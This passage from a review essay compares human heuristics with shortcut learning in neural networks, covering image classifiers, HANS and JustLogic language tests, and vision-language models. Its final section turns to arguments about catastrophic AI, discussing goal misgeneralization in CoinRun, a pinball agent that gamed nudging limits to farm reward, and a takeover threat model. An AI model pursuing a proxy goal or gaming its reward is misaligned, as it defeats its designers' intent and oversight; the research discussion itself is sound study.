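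These findings are compatible with *Feature blindness* if both kinds of learner start with whatever is easy, but different things are easy for each. The bug networks received the three features as ready-made numbers, so no feature was harder to extract than another. In Malhotra's pictures the features had to be extracted, and a single coloured patch is easy for a convolutional network but nearly useless to a person with limited memory. A feature's availability therefore depends on the learner as well as the picture. On this account, people and networks are alike in starting with what is easy, but that doesn't make a network's shortcut as sensible as the cue a person would choose. The easy cue for people is shape, which happens to be reliable in most of the places where they meet objects.

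### Scenes and sentences

Some shortcuts have closer parallels in everyday perception. Like image classifiers, people use the background when they recognise objects. They are faster and more accurate when an object belongs in its scene, which *The Effect of Consistency on Short-Term Memory for Scenes* calls the scene consistency effect. In one experiment it describes, people saw a colour picture for only 80 milliseconds and then named what they had seen.

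Early studies used line drawings and asked people to choose between answers. According to *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, people detected a fire hydrant on a street better than a sofa there, but critics objected that the researchers had not allowed for response bias. Someone who sees a street and little else may guess "hydrant". Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, add that later researchers had difficulty replicating the early effect. More recent studies ask people to type the object's name instead of choosing from a list.

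When someone guesses an object from the street around it, the guess is a nuisance for psychologists who want to know whether context sharpens perception. In a comparison with shortcut learning, it counts as evidence of cue use, because a network does the same when it answers "cow" on seeing grass. Context also seems to help when it is not in the same picture as the object. In *Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects*, Leroy, Faure and Spotorno (2020) showed the scene and the object in separate pictures in four of their five experiments, and people still categorised both better when the two belonged together.

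The object also influenced how people perceived the scene, so people were combining two sources of information that usually agree. Combining them helps because objects tend to appear in familiar settings, such as hydrants on streets, and Xiao's networks benefited from backgrounds for the same reason. However, the experiments with people mostly use very brief glimpses, in which the object is hard to make out. The networks' failures to recognize cows on beaches are more troubling because the animal is in plain view.

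People also use shortcuts to understand language. In English the first noun of a sentence usually names whoever performs the action, so a listener can often rely on a noun-verb-noun rule, which treats the first noun as the one acting and the second as the one acted on. This pattern is central to David Townsend and Thomas Bever's theory of comprehension, in which people first form a rough meaning from such patterns and then check it against a full grammatical analysis. *Good enough processing* calls such heuristics "fast and frugal" and reports a test of the noun-verb-noun rule by the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira. She played people unambiguous sentences and asked them who had performed the action.

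One of her sentences was "The dog was bitten by the man". According to *Information Structure Influences Depth of Syntactic Processing*, a large proportion of people named the dog as the biter. The paper points out that word order and plausibility both favour this mistake, because the dog comes first and dogs bite men more often than men bite dogs. *Use of Parsing Heuristics in the Comprehension of Passive Sentences* also notes that misreadings often match what is plausible. An example in which both cues favour the same answer can't show which cue people used.

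Later evidence suggests that people don't apply the word-order rule to every unusual sentence. In German experiments reported in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, people mostly understood implausible passives literally, but often misread implausible sentences that put the object before the subject. The paper explains this as inference about what the speaker meant:

P(meaning | sentence) ∝ P(meaning) × P(sentence | meaning).

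The first factor on the right is how plausible the meaning is, and the second is how likely a speaker who meant that is to produce this sentence by mistake. German marks subject and object partly by the article, so a speaker can easily turn an ordinary sentence into an odd object-first one by swapping two articles. Turning a sensible passive into an odd one takes a less likely error, such as swapping an article with a preposition, so people accept the odd meaning. If this is right, some apparent laziness is a reasonable way to deal with speakers who make mistakes.

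The overlap rule that BERT learned from MNLI resembles the noun-verb-noun rule only in part. A reader who follows the noun-verb-noun rule would take the judge to be the caller in both "The judge was called by the lawyer" and "The judge called the lawyer", and would wrongly conclude that the first entails the second. Nearly all of McCoy's hundred networks made the same error on sentences of this kind. But the same reader would see that "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge", because the first nouns differ. The BERT in the original HANS study got every such pair wrong. The human rule ignores some of the grammar but uses word order, which is highly informative in English, while the overlap rule ignores word order too.

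### Deriving heuristics from a limit on complexity

If people's simple rules are a good use of limited resources, we should be able to derive the rules from the limits. Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, did this with a network trained by meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks until it learns how to learn new ones. After training, its weights stay fixed, and it adapts to each new task only through its internal activity.

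In each task the network had to choose the better of two options, A and B, described by four numerical features. The probability that A is better depends on a weighted sum of the differences:

P(A is better) = Φ((w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄) / (√2 σ)),

where xᵢ is the difference between A and B on feature i, wᵢ is that feature's importance and σ is the amount of noise. The network did not know the weights and had ten comparisons with feedback to estimate them. A rule that uses only the first feature corresponds to the weights (1, 0, 0, 0), and a rule that counts all features equally corresponds to (1, 1, 1, 1). The network could settle on either or on anything in between.

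The limit entered through the quantity that training minimised:

prediction loss + β × description length.

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify the network's weights, and β sets the penalty for each bit. With β at zero, complexity carried no penalty. The researchers also chose a measure of description length that favours networks with few connections.

To classify the resulting strategies, Binz and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth. For d features with non-negative weights it is

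G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d Σᵢ wᵢ).

Equal weights give 0. With four features, putting all the weight on one gives the maximum, 6 / 8 = 0.75. What the limited network learned depended on the information about the features available to it in advance. The researchers then tested people on the same kinds of task, presented as a sports competition between aliens.

| Known in advance | Strategy of the limited network | What people did |
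|---|---|---|
| Order of importance | Uses only the most important feature | The single-feature rule fitted 23 of 28 people best |
| Direction of each feature's effect | Weights all features equally | The equal-weights rule fitted 24 of 24 people best |
| Neither | Weights the features individually | The limited network fitted 22 of 27 people best |

In the last case people saw only two features, because many had done little better than chance with four. People could look at all the features without penalty in every condition, so they were not saving on information gathering. People whose choices suggested a tighter limit on complexity tended to answer faster.

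The network without the limit trained on the same environments, and at first its strategies leaned towards the same heuristics. As it saw more comparisons, it began to weigh several features. Binz and colleagues conclude that adaptation to an environment justifies heuristics only when resources are also limited. That is a problem for a defence of shortcuts that appeals only to the environment where the network learned.

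An ordinary image classifier has no explicit penalty on its description length, although Marty and colleagues argue that training behaves as if it had one. More importantly, the learners pick different cues. The limited network used a single feature when it had information about which feature was most important, so its rule resembles take-the-best. But Hermann's networks overused a feature because the researchers had amplified it, even when another feature was more predictive. The derivation justifies relying on one good cue, but not on one that is merely conspicuous.

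### Networks trained on realistic tasks

Binz and colleagues had to invent their environments. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) tried to approximate the real environment by having a language model, Claude 2, write thousands of sorting problems. One problem is to tell healthy foods from unhealthy ones by their sodium, fat and protein. The researchers compared the problems with 28 real data sets and found similar statistics. For instance, in both, a simple classifier levelled off at about 75% accuracy and classification depended mostly on a few features.

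They then meta-trained a transformer on these problems and gave it classic laboratory tasks. One was a set of six sorting tasks from 1961, ranging from applying a rule on one feature to memorising every item. (The fifth is the rule with exceptions that Rubruck and colleagues used.) The transformer's error rates were much closer to people's than those of a similar network trained on artificial problems, with a mean squared difference of 0.03 compared with 0.26. In another task, it classified six out of seven new items similarly to people. It best fitted the individual choices of an estimated 43% of people, only slightly more than the 41% best fitted by an older psychological model.

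This gives some support to the reply about a lifetime's environment, which *Feature blindness* did not. Malhotra's network was trained on one large task before it saw the novel objects, while this one was trained on thousands of small tasks, which is more like growing up. Its preferences came from that training and carried over to tasks it had never seen. But it received features as numbers, so we can't tell from this study whether similar training would produce a lasting preference for shape.

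The environment is also only as realistic as the language model's representation of the world. Jagadish and colleagues warn that the problems are biased towards American and Western life. They told the model in their prompts that a psychologist needed the problems for an experiment, so the results may partly reflect how psychologists design experiments. The transformer also learned much faster than people. In one task, it needed two blocks of practice to generalise as people did after 16 or more. The researchers hope to narrow this gap by adding limits on computation.

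Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, extended the method to 15 experiments, including some on predicting one quantity from another. About three quarters of the relationships the language model generated were straight lines, and most of these sloped upwards. People learn rising lines more easily than falling ones, as did the network trained on these relationships.

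Jagadish and colleagues repeated Binz's three conditions for choices between two options, using realistic problems. The average Gini coefficient was 0.34 when the network had trained on problems where the features' order of importance was known, 0.07 when their directions were known and 0.18 when neither was known. The conditions rank in the same order as they do for people. The network was still using several features on average in the first condition, although Jagadish and colleagues describe that result as one-reason decision-making. With four features, the maximum coefficient is 0.75, and weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would give 0.38. They acknowledge that their models largely ignore cognitive constraints, which may be why training on realistic problems moved the network only part of the way towards the human rule.

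## Changing or widening the environment

People can stop using a heuristic when it no longer works, which is partly why psychologists call heuristics adaptive. An ordinary image classifier can't do this. Its rule may suit the training distribution well, but when the cue fails, someone has to notice and retrain the network.

### How people change rules

In *SSL*, Rieskamp and Otto (2006) studied how people learn which strategy to use. Participants made 168 choices between two investments, using criteria whose validities they knew, and got feedback after each choice. For one group, the correct investment was the one favoured by the most valid criterion that separated the two, so take-the-best worked well. For the other, several weaker criteria could together outweigh a stronger one, so weighing all the criteria worked better. According to Binz and colleagues, people initially preferred weighing.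 With feedback, the first group's choices moved towards take-the-best and the second group's towards weighing.

Rieskamp and Otto explain this with a simple learning model. Each strategy i has an expectancy q_i, which starts at some initial value and grows by the payoff each time the person uses the strategy successfully. The chance of choosing a strategy is its share of the total:

P(i) = q_i / Σ q_j.

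The model also implies that past success with a strategy makes people slow to abandon it. Suppose a correct answer earns 7 points, and a person's expectancy has reached 560 for take-the-best and 140 for weighing. The person will try weighing in one decision out of five. If the environment changes so that weighing always earns 7 points and take-the-best earns nothing, the person will make about 170 decisions, on average, before the two strategies are equally likely.

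Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, compared the model with an experiment by Bröder and Schiffer. People made 160 choices among shares, and for half of them the environment changed after the 80th. Of those who moved to an environment that favoured weighing, only 27% used weighing in the second half, compared with 70% of those who had been in that environment from the start. After the opposite change, 65% used take-the-best. The 65% figure is uncertain because Bröder and Schiffer's own analysis, which allowed for more kinds of weighing, found no such switch. People still adapted somewhat faster than the model predicts.

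In *SSL*'s model, people learn which strategy works best on average. *When to use which heuristic* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2015) tested whether people can also choose a strategy to suit each problem. It asked 120 people to make 30 decisions about which of two companies should get a loan. Take-the-best and weighing gave different answers every time, and each was right in half of the cases. Always using the same strategy would therefore have scored 50%, but the participants scored 64.6%.

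Lieder and Griffiths extend the idea to sorting and mental arithmetic in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017). They conclude that people use features of a problem to predict how accurate each strategy will be and how long it will take, then choose the best trade-off. People in the loan experiment may instead have used a single, more complex rule throughout. They also showed no measurable improvement over the 30 decisions, so they probably already had the skill when they started.

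Saving effort doesn't explain the mistakes, because people did worse on the loans where the simpler strategy, take-the-best, was right. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) also questions the assumption that weighing cues takes more mental effort than relying on a single cue.

People can also overrule the recognition heuristic, the rule of choosing the option they have heard of. In a 2003 study, Daniel Oppenheimer asked students to compare nearby towns they knew were small with cities he had invented, and the students usually judged the invented city to be larger. They may have overruled recognition by using a better cue, their knowledge of the town's size.

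Malhotra's participants could not learn to use a single coloured patch, even when told what to look for. Their rigidity is compatible with all this if people can readily change how much weight they give to cues they already perceive and remember, but struggle to start using a cue they can't perceive or remember.

### Why a classifier keeps its rule

A standard image classifier calculates each answer from one picture and a fixed set of weights. It receives no feedback after training, so its mistakes don't change its later answers. Its confidence score usually doesn't reveal a mistake either, because the cue that produces the wrong answer also produces a high score.

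This comparison is a little unfair to networks, because the people in the strategy experiments learned whether their answers were right. A network with fixed weights may still adapt if its input includes such feedback, as the input to Binz's meta-trained network did. An image classifier that handles each picture separately can't adapt this way, so its counterpart to learning from feedback is retraining.

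### Retraining on balanced groups

The usual repair starts by dividing the training data into groups by both label and cue. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each pairing of two kinds of bird with two kinds of background. The two groups in which bird and background match contain 3,498 and 1,057 pictures, and the two in which they conflict contain 184 and 56. Errors on the two smallest groups therefore hardly affect the average loss.

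Engineers can balance the groups by discarding pictures until each has 56, but this leaves only 224 of the original 4,795. They can instead keep everything and give the rare pictures more weight, so that one from the smallest group counts about 62 times as much as one from the largest. A method called Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) changes the objective and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

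minimise max_g (average loss in group g).

According to Kirichenko and colleagues, simple balancing can compete with more elaborate methods if engineers tune it carefully.

All of this requires someone to know the cue and record it for each picture. When nobody has done so, engineers can train one network, assume that its mistakes are the cases where a shortcut failed, and give those cases more weight when training a second network. But these methods still need validation data with plenty of exceptions to the shortcut in order to choose the best settings, and Delzer and Bender point out that such data are often lacking.

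Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues used on their Waterbirds networks, is much cheaper. It keeps the features h₁, h₂, … from the earlier layers and changes only the weights in the final sum:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

The method amounts to ordinary logistic regression on a small balanced set, and it matched or beat the best existing fixes on standard tests. In large networks trained on ImageNet, it reduced reliance on backgrounds and texture after a few minutes on a single graphics processor. It worked considerably better with pictures held back from training than with the original training pictures, probably because the network had already fitted the exceptions in the training set.

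Changing only the last layer's weights resembles a person's switch between take-the-best and weighing, since both strategies use the same criteria but differ in how much each one counts. It also has a similar limit, because new weights can't restore a feature that the network has lost before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky trained the new classifier on features selected from all the layers, which significantly improved accuracy on the worst group in several standard tests (*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, 2024).

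Unlike a person, who adjusts after a run of bad results, a network needs engineers to suspect a particular cue, collect examples that go against it and decide that these examples matter. The repaired network then has another fixed rule, adapted to an environment where the old cue carries no information, so it will ignore that cue if the cue becomes useful again.

### The cost of deleting a cue

Some engineers remove the cue from the input. For instance, they may delete words such as "gay" or "black" to stop a network from rating comments as toxic because they mention a group of people. Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a cue can lower accuracy even when it contains no information that the other features lack.

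In a small example, two core features determine the answer exactly, and the spurious feature s is just a combination of them:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and s = z₁ + αz₂.

The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. It gives no information about z₂. Many sets of weights fit it, and standard training tends towards the set with the smallest sum of squares.

- Without s, the model learns 2z₁, with a sum of squares of 4. It ignores z₂ completely.
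- With s, it learns z₁ + s, with a sum of squares of only 2. Substituting the definition of s turns this into 2z₁ + αz₂.

If α is 2, the model that uses the spurious feature is exactly right on every new case, while the model without it is wrong whenever z₂ is not zero. If α is −2, using the spurious feature makes predictions worse, because the model gives z₂ a weight of −2 when the right weight is 2. Whether deleting s helps therefore depends on how s relates to parts of the problem that were absent from the training data, and on how often those parts occur in use.

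Khani and Liang found similar effects in networks trained on 1,000 labelled photographs of celebrities. The task was to tell whether the person wore lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether they wore earrings. The table gives accuracy with and without that feature as an extra input.

| Person in the photograph wears | Share of photographs | With the earrings feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
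| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| All photographs | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Deleting the feature greatly helped the people who wore only earrings, but they were few, and overall accuracy fell by a point. The environment is the same either way, so whether to delete the feature depends on whether the goal is average accuracy or accuracy for the worst-served group.

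Removing one cue can also increase reliance on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from the inputs, the network became slightly more sensitive to earrings. They also prove that deleting a cue can raise the error even when the data are balanced, so that the cue and the label are statistically independent in both training and use.

The loss is largest when there is little training data, and in an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits it shrank as the training set grew. Khani and Liang also recovered most of the loss by using the model with the earrings feature to label 50,000 more photographs, then training a model without the feature on those labels. The second model reached 83.2% accuracy.

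### Using a cue only where it is reliable

Deleting a cue is a crude remedy when the cue is useful in some situations and misleading in others. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of the speed of the car in the next lane. A self-driving car shouldn't run a red light because its neighbour does, or slow down because its neighbour is about to turn left. But if the neighbour brakes at a pedestrian crossing, there may be someone on the crossing whom the self-driving car's sensors can't detect. It would therefore be dangerous for the system either to always ignore the neighbour's speed or to always use it.

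Ghosal and colleagues divide the decision into two stages. People first mark which features a reliable driver should use in each of a small fraction of the training examples, and one network learns to predict these marks. A second network learns to drive, or to classify, while ignoring the features that the first network predicts are irrelevant. In use, the relevant features can change from one moment to the next without retraining.

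The method improved on the alternatives by about 15% in simulated control tasks, 6% in image classification and 5% in predicting the motion of real vehicles. The alternatives included training a separate network for each context and applying worst-group training to every combination of group and context.

This is close to Lieder and Griffiths' account of people, in which features of the problem determine which strategy to use. It is also a better model for ecological rationality than either keeping or deleting a shortcut, because a cue gets weight only in the environments where using it is justified. However, people have to specify which environments those are. Ghosal and colleagues also assume that every context in use has already appeared in training, so their method doesn't address what a car should do in a new kind of situation.

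### Pretraining and the few exceptions

Engineers might avoid repairs by training networks on a much wider environment from the start. Language models pretrained on large amounts of text do better than others on HANS, the test in which shared words often mislead. Tu and colleagues compared several of these models after training them on MNLI. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much text.

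| Model | Text in pretraining | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size, not pretrained | none | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT, base size | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT, large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, base size | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa, large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Always answering "entailment" scores 50% on HANS. If the large RoBERTa was right on nearly all the pairs where the overlap rules hold, it was right on a little over half of the pairs where the rules fail.

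Tu and colleagues attribute the gains to the few hundred MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule, rather than to the variety of the pretraining text, because most of the models fell to near chance on HANS without such pairs. This evidence suggests that pretraining helps a model learn more from the few examples showing that shared words can mislead, but doesn't enable it to work this out without them.

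A second task shows the limits of pretraining. Quora Question Pairs has about 364,000 pairs of questions, and a system must decide whether the two questions in each pair mean the same thing. Only 247 pairs use the same words but differ in meaning. PAWS is a test made of such pairs, including "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The pretrained models scored between 36% and 43% on it, while BERT without pretraining scored 41%.

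PAWS pairs are harder to learn from than HANS pairs. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS examples, accuracy quickly reached 100%, but with nearly 12,000 PAWS examples, the models had difficulty reaching 90%. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complicated grammar. Training on several related tasks at once improved results on the misleading pairs without lowering ordinary accuracy, again mainly by helping models learn from the exceptions.

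All the models in the table trained on the same MNLI pairs, so those pairs alone can't explain how much each model relied on overlap. A defender of shortcuts would have to count the pretraining text as part of the environment too.

### Word overlap in current language models

Large language models now answer questions of this sort without special training on a dataset like MNLI. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests them with computer-generated arguments. A model reads a paragraph of premises, such as "If relics are artifacts, then fertilizers contain phosphorus", and decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given those premises. The content is deliberately unrelated to reality, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. The models tested in the current version include GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, though newer models have since appeared.

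Chen and colleagues found a shortcut in their own test. True and false statements repeat a proposition from the paragraph, while uncertain statements usually contain one that isn't there. On average, the paragraph contains about 84% of the content words of a true or false statement but only 29% of those of an uncertain one. A rule that gives the answer "uncertain" when the proposition is missing, and otherwise relies on negating phrases, is right 71.8% of the time using the text alone. With access to the symbols behind the sentences, its accuracy rises to 79.6%, which is higher than that of seven of the ten models tested.

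To see how much the models owed to this rule, the researchers scored them again on the items where it can't help.

| | All items | True and false items only | Items the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 75.7% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9% | 74.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 51.0% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.6% | 47.6% | 49.1% |
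| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8% | 29.0% | 43.5% |
| People | 73.0% | 67.9% | 77.8% |

GPT-5.5 loses 5.6 points between the first column and the last, and DeepSeek R1 loses 14.6. People gain 4.8, although the human figures come from only 18 participants with seven questions each. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shortcut inflated weaker models' scores substantially and the strongest model's score very little.

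Even these losses probably overstate the models' reliance on overlap. Every model does best on items whose answer is "uncertain", and these are underrepresented among the items the rule gets wrong. More than four-fifths of those items have the answer "true" or "false", compared with about two-thirds of the whole test. The second column is therefore a fairer baseline than the first. Measured against it, GPT-5.5 and Gemini each lose only 1.9 points, and GPT-4o gains 4.1. DeepSeek R1 still loses 8.0, but that figure is based on at most about a hundred items.

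The kinds of mistake are more informative. A model with BERT's old shortcut would accept a false statement as true because its words appear in the premises. GPT-5.5 almost never did this, so in this test the shortcut has practically disappeared. The published rates imply that nearly all of GPT-5.5's errors on true and false items were answers of "uncertain", as if it had failed to find the proof. GPT-4o-mini answered "uncertain" on about half of these items, even though they shared words with the premises.

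A model could still use overlap in another way, by answering "uncertain" whenever the statement's words are missing from the paragraph and reasoning only about the other statements. This rule is mostly sound, because a consistent set of premises can't settle whether a simple proposition is true if that proposition appears nowhere in them. To detect a model that relied on missing words alone, the test would need uncertain statements built from the paragraph's own propositions.

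### Backgrounds in vision-language models

Visual shortcuts have been more persistent. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested models that take both images and text, asking questions such as "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" They used GPT-4 to list up to 32 things that often appear with each kind of object, such as a road with a fire hydrant. They then used an object detector to rank photographs by how clearly they showed each cue, and compared the models' answers on the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs.

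The table shows how often each model answered "yes" on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Qwen3.5, the newest of the five, dates from February 2026.

| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, no cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
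| LLaVA 1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

All five models missed more objects when the usual surroundings were absent, and reported more objects that weren't there when the surroundings were present. Some of the cues had also misled earlier models. A bird feeder without a bird made LLaVA report a bird, much as it had made ImageNet classifiers report hummingbirds.

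Qwen3.5 looks best in this table, but on a set of ImageNet photographs its false detection rate with the cue present was 18.8%, the highest of the five models. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the size of the gaps. For each object, the researchers report the cue with the largest gap, which favours large numbers, although they checked the gaps against a random baseline. The photographs were not edited, so those without the cue may be harder for other reasons, such as the object being smaller or partly hidden. COCO's labels also miss some objects. The researchers excluded three categories for this reason, but an unlabelled object is most likely to appear in its usual surroundings, where a correct "yes" would count as a false detection.

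Part of the problem arises in these models' vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers for the language model to use. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers directly on an encoder's output and found an average gap of about 6 points, similar to Qwen2-VL's on the same photographs.

### Switching rules on instruction

People can change strategy when told to, and a model that follows instructions might too. Hosseini and colleagues tested this with three of the models. In one version, they asked the model to describe the picture before answering. In another, they named the most misleading cue for the object. The table gives the recognition gap (the difference in correct detections with and without the cue) and the rate of false detections when the cue is present.

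| | Qwen2-VL | Llama 3.2 | LLaVA 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition gap, plain question | 6.2 points | 10.4 points | 6.2 points |
| Recognition gap, description first | 12.9 points | 10.8 points | 17.3 points |
| Recognition gap, cue named | 8.1 points | 9.6 points | 6.9 points |
| False detections, plain question | 9.5% | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| False detections, description first | 4.0% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
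| False detections, cue named | 4.8% | 10.3% | 9.5% |

Naming the cue left the recognition gap almost unchanged. Asking for a description first cut false detections considerably, but Qwen2-VL and LLaVA also missed many more real objects, especially when the objects were outside their usual surroundings. The change in these two models was mostly a general shift towards answering "no". Only Llama reduced its false detections without missing many more real objects. A general instruction to concentrate on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds raised false detections in all three models and nearly doubled them in LLaVA.

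As with Malhotra's participants, an instruction can change how a person or a model uses the information they have already extracted, but it doesn't help them extract better information. If the encoder represents a hydrant in a warehouse poorly, telling the model to ignore the street will help little. Hosseini and colleagues tried these prompts only on older, fairly small models without special training in reasoning, so stronger models may respond better.

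Extra reasoning can help more in text, where the premises are available word for word. On JustLogic, GPT-4o scored 53.8% when it answered directly and 71.4% when it explored several lines of reasoning and chose among them, but the same procedure lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.0% to 48.6%. Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee a higher score either. OpenAI's o1-mini, which was trained to reason, scored 62.0%, below GPT-4o's 65.6% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

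Models that can reason and follow instructions are therefore closer to human rule-switching than a fixed image classifier is, at least in text. But neither JustLogic nor *SpurLens* tests whether a model can change strategy after learning that the old one no longer works, which is the ability Rieskamp and Otto measured. A language model could do this without retraining, because feedback on its earlier answers can be part of its input. Lieder and Griffiths' loan decisions would make a good test, since a model that stuck to either take-the-best or weighing would get only half of them right.

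## What the claim implies for arguments about advanced AI

Some arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe assume that a trained system will pursue a goal wherever it operates. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines the usual case before criticising it. The first step in that case is that any superhuman AI system is likely to be "goal-directed". The fear is that a very capable system with the wrong goal would find it could achieve more by taking control away from people. Shortcuts seem to make the first step less secure, because a network that relies on them has learned rules that work in familiar conditions.

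### The inference

The best-known source for this line of thought is Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system takes actions and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Turner disagrees with the many people who expect this to produce a system that seeks reward. He describes reward as something that "chisels" habits of computation into a network. For example, a robot trained to put trash in a bin might acquire a rule to grab trash whenever it appears near the centre of its view.

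Turner also points out that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever accompanies reward in training. If the goal is always the only red object, an agent that heads for red objects earns as much reward as one that heads for the goal. The stars and moons example has the same ambiguity, but it involves labels rather than actions.

Turner and Quintin Pope built a wider theory on similar ideas. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was working, summarises it as the view that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, which form through reinforcement. The interviewer on the podcast AXRP (2023) asked Pope whether superhuman AI would coherently optimise one thing or look more like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

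Turner's essay doesn't rest on shortcut experiments, but one can use them to support a similar conclusion:

1. Networks often learn rules that fit cues in their training distribution and differ from what their designers intended.
2. This is true of systems that choose actions as well as of classifiers.
3. A system made of such rules does not maximise any one goal in every situation.
4. More capable systems with more varied training will still be like this.
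5. Some arguments for catastrophe require a system that does maximise one goal in every situation, so those arguments are weaker than they seem.

The evidence from classifiers supports the first premise well, but it can't support the rest because a classifier outputs a label and then stops. For example, the classifier that labeled a Ferrari as a horse because of a source tag took no further steps in which it could have pursued anything.

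### A pinball player that ignores the flippers

The network that Lapuschkin and colleagues watched playing Atari's *Video Pinball* does take a long series of actions. For each possible action it estimates Q, the total reward to expect in the long run, and the software normally carries out the action with the highest estimate. Training moves the estimate for an action towards

reward now + γ × (highest Q in the next situation),

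where γ sets how much later rewards count. Choosing a maximum is therefore part of how this agent works, although what it maximises is only its own estimate. Turner limits the essay's argument to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, so it doesn't cover this agent.

The agent never used the flippers. It nudged the table to send the ball through a pipe at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. Heatmaps suggest that it tracked its progress by the icons at the bottom of the screen. It then moved the ball to the left and bounced it through another pipe indefinitely, collecting points and increasing a bonus that the game awards when the ball is lost. It nudged often enough to steer the ball without triggering a "tilt". Lapuschkin and colleagues describe this behavior as highly strategic and aimed at long-term reward, and it is hard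 to see it as a simple one-cue rule.

The agent's strategy depended on how much nudging the Atari software tolerates. A real pinball machine would tilt after a few strong movements, and the researchers expected the agent to do well only until somebody updated the game. They didn't test a changed version, so we don't know how much of its skill the agent would have kept.

A second agent, trained by the same method on *Breakout*, is better evidence for locally fitted rules. In this game, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. The agent learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around above it, a strategy that takes many steps to produce a benefit. But when it lost a ball late in the game with the paddle off-centre, it kept moving right against the edge of the screen instead of pressing the button for a new ball. Early in training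 it had learned to press that button, but it had rarely needed to with so few bricks left. The game resumed only if one of the agent's occasional random actions happened to be that button press.

So an agent can plan well in familiar positions and fail at something trivial in an unfamiliar one. But this was a failure of skill, so it tells us little about whether the agent's skilled behaviour serves a single goal.

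### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated a cue from the goal while leaving the agent's skills intact. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The levels varied, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The agent learned by a policy-gradient method, so Turner's argument covers it.

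When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it but still navigated competently to the end of the level. "Move right" and "go to the coin" had been equally good rules in training, each with a validity and coverage of 1.00, and the agent had mostly learned the first.

Scores alone can hide this. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests the small difference may come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

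Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, much as a few hundred exceptions to the word-overlap cue improved BERT's.

The researchers also found that two parts of the agent had learned different cues. The actor chooses the moves, while the critic estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on its estimates. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor moved the agent through it all 114 times the agent got there, away from the position the critic valued most. The disagreement did not make the agent hesitate, because only the actor controls behaviour after training, but it does make it harder to treat the agent as having acquired one goal from its rewards.

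### A wrong goal or a local rule

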